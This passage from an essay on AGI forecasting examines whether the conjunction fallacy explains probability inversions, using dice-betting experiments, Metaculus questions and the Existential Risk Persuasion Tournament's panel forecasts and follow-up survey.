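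One objection is that the people who didn't read about the invasion may have made no mistake in logic and just failed to think of a reason for a diplomatic break. A different experiment avoids this problem by showing everyone both options. Students bet on a sequence of colours and could win $25 if it appeared in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. "Green, red, green, red, red, red" contains all of "red, green, red, red, red", so it can never be the better bet. Yet 65% of the 125 students who played for real money chose it, probably because it has a larger share of green. Rewards for accuracy, such as Metaculus's scores, may therefore not be enough to prevent the mistake.

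The Istanbul design resembles Metaculus, where different people often forecast the composite and the component. The Istanbul estimates were tiny, and the largest difference was a third of a percentage point. The effect could be larger at the probabilities common on Metaculus. In the three examples, the added cause multiplied the odds by between 1.4 and 3.4. If it did the same to an event with a 50% chance, forecasters would give the combination between 59% and 77%, and 77% would be a serious inversion. This extrapolates far beyond the data.

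The comparison is also weaker because an invasion can lead to a diplomatic break, whereas passing an exam doesn't lead to a robot building a car. People might still see AGI as a common cause, since a system that can do anything can do all four tasks. Someone reasoned in a similar way in the comments on *On the Loebner Silver Prize*, answering doubts about an early date by suggesting that AI might first take over AI research. A person asked only about a chatbot contest or a robot that builds computers might never think of that possibility.

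People also make this mistake less often when they can see how the events are related. When the psychologists gave another 88 students the correct argument about the dice and a tempting wrong one, 76% chose the correct argument. The AGI questions already number their conditions, which should remind forecasters that each condition is another chance to fail. The fallacy may add a few points to a composite's probability, but all 13 pairs can be explained without it.

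### When one panel answers everything

If different crowds cause inversions, inversions should be rarer when the same people answer all the questions. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) allows a partial test. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had 80 superforecasters and 89 experts make forecasts, discuss them in teams and write down their reasons.

In one question, forecasters predicted when the first "advanced AI" would arrive, defined as a unified system that met four conditions. Three came from Metaculus's general AI question: the two-hour adversarial Turing test, the exams and the interview-level coding problems. The fourth, learning Montezuma's Revenge within 100 hours, replaced that question's requirement to build the car. Hadshar considers this composite harder than weakly general AI and easier than general AI.

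| Forecast on 31 October 2022 | Median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | 2028 | – |
| Metaculus, general AI | 2040 | – |
| Tournament composite, all experts (23–24 people) | 2046 | 2029–2097 |
| Tournament composite, AI experts (9 people) | 2046 | 2029–2100 |
| Tournament composite, superforecasters (32–34 people) | 2060 | 2035–2120 |

The tournament's composite should have come between the two Metaculus dates, but it came after both. Metaculus forecasters expected general AI 20 years before the superforecasters expected something easier. The gap came from a deliberate disagreement. One team wrote that the tournament's question was easier than Metaculus's AGI question and that Metaculus forecasters would presumably give it an earlier date. But the team thought they were underestimating how hard it is for one system to learn several tasks.

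The teams had clearly read the conditions. One team expected the exam and coding conditions to be met first, but thought that meeting all four would be much harder. Another doubted that anybody would aim for exactly these four abilities, so a system might have to be far more capable to meet them as a by-product. Proving that it could play an old Atari game might not be a priority. The length of the list made these forecasters expect a later date, which is the opposite of the conjunction fallacy. Having to write down reasons for their teammates may have helped them avoid it.

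Hadshar gives a date for the composite but not for its four conditions. A survey after the tournament is more useful here because the same people forecast two versions of the same event. They gave the chance of transformative AI by 2070, defined as world GDP in some year exceeding 115% of its previous record. They also gave the chance of that much growth by 2100, in a question that didn't mention AI. Anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100, so the second answer should be at least as high as the first.

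| Group | "Transformative AI" by 2070 | The same growth by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (78) | 3.8% | 3% |
| All experts (58) | 16% | 10% |
| AI experts (23) | 15% | 5% |

All three groups got the order wrong. If the same 23 AI experts answered both questions, at least 12 gave 15% or more by 2070, and at least 12 gave 5% or less by 2100. Since there were only 23 experts, at least one must have done both. So inversions can occur within a single panel, and having different people answer each question can't fully explain them.

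This is also better evidence than anything from Metaculus that people forecast the label rather than its definition. The survey defined transformative AI by the growth figure alone, but the question that used the name got a higher probability even though it allowed 30 fewer years. Similarly, about 36% of experts gave AGI at least an even chance by 2070 when the survey defined it as AI that could cheaply replace human labour, or change the world as much. Yet 61% agreed that "AGI will arise within the next 50 years", a deadline only about two years later.

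The survey was less careful than the tournament because it offered no reward for accuracy and people answered alone. During the tournament, the AI experts who later took the survey had given the growth question 25%, which would have been consistent with 15% by 2070. But that figure came from only five people, so the difference might be due to who answered. Discussion also didn't always reduce disagreement. During the tournament, the spread of dates for the composite narrowed by 38% among superforecasters but widened by 35% among AI experts.

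The panel's late dates now look doubtful. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found superforecasters and experts about equally accurate overall. But the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* notes that AI benchmarks had advanced faster than expected. The 2040 composite forecast was therefore probably better than the 2060 one, even though the 2060 forecast came from people who had discussed the conditions at length.
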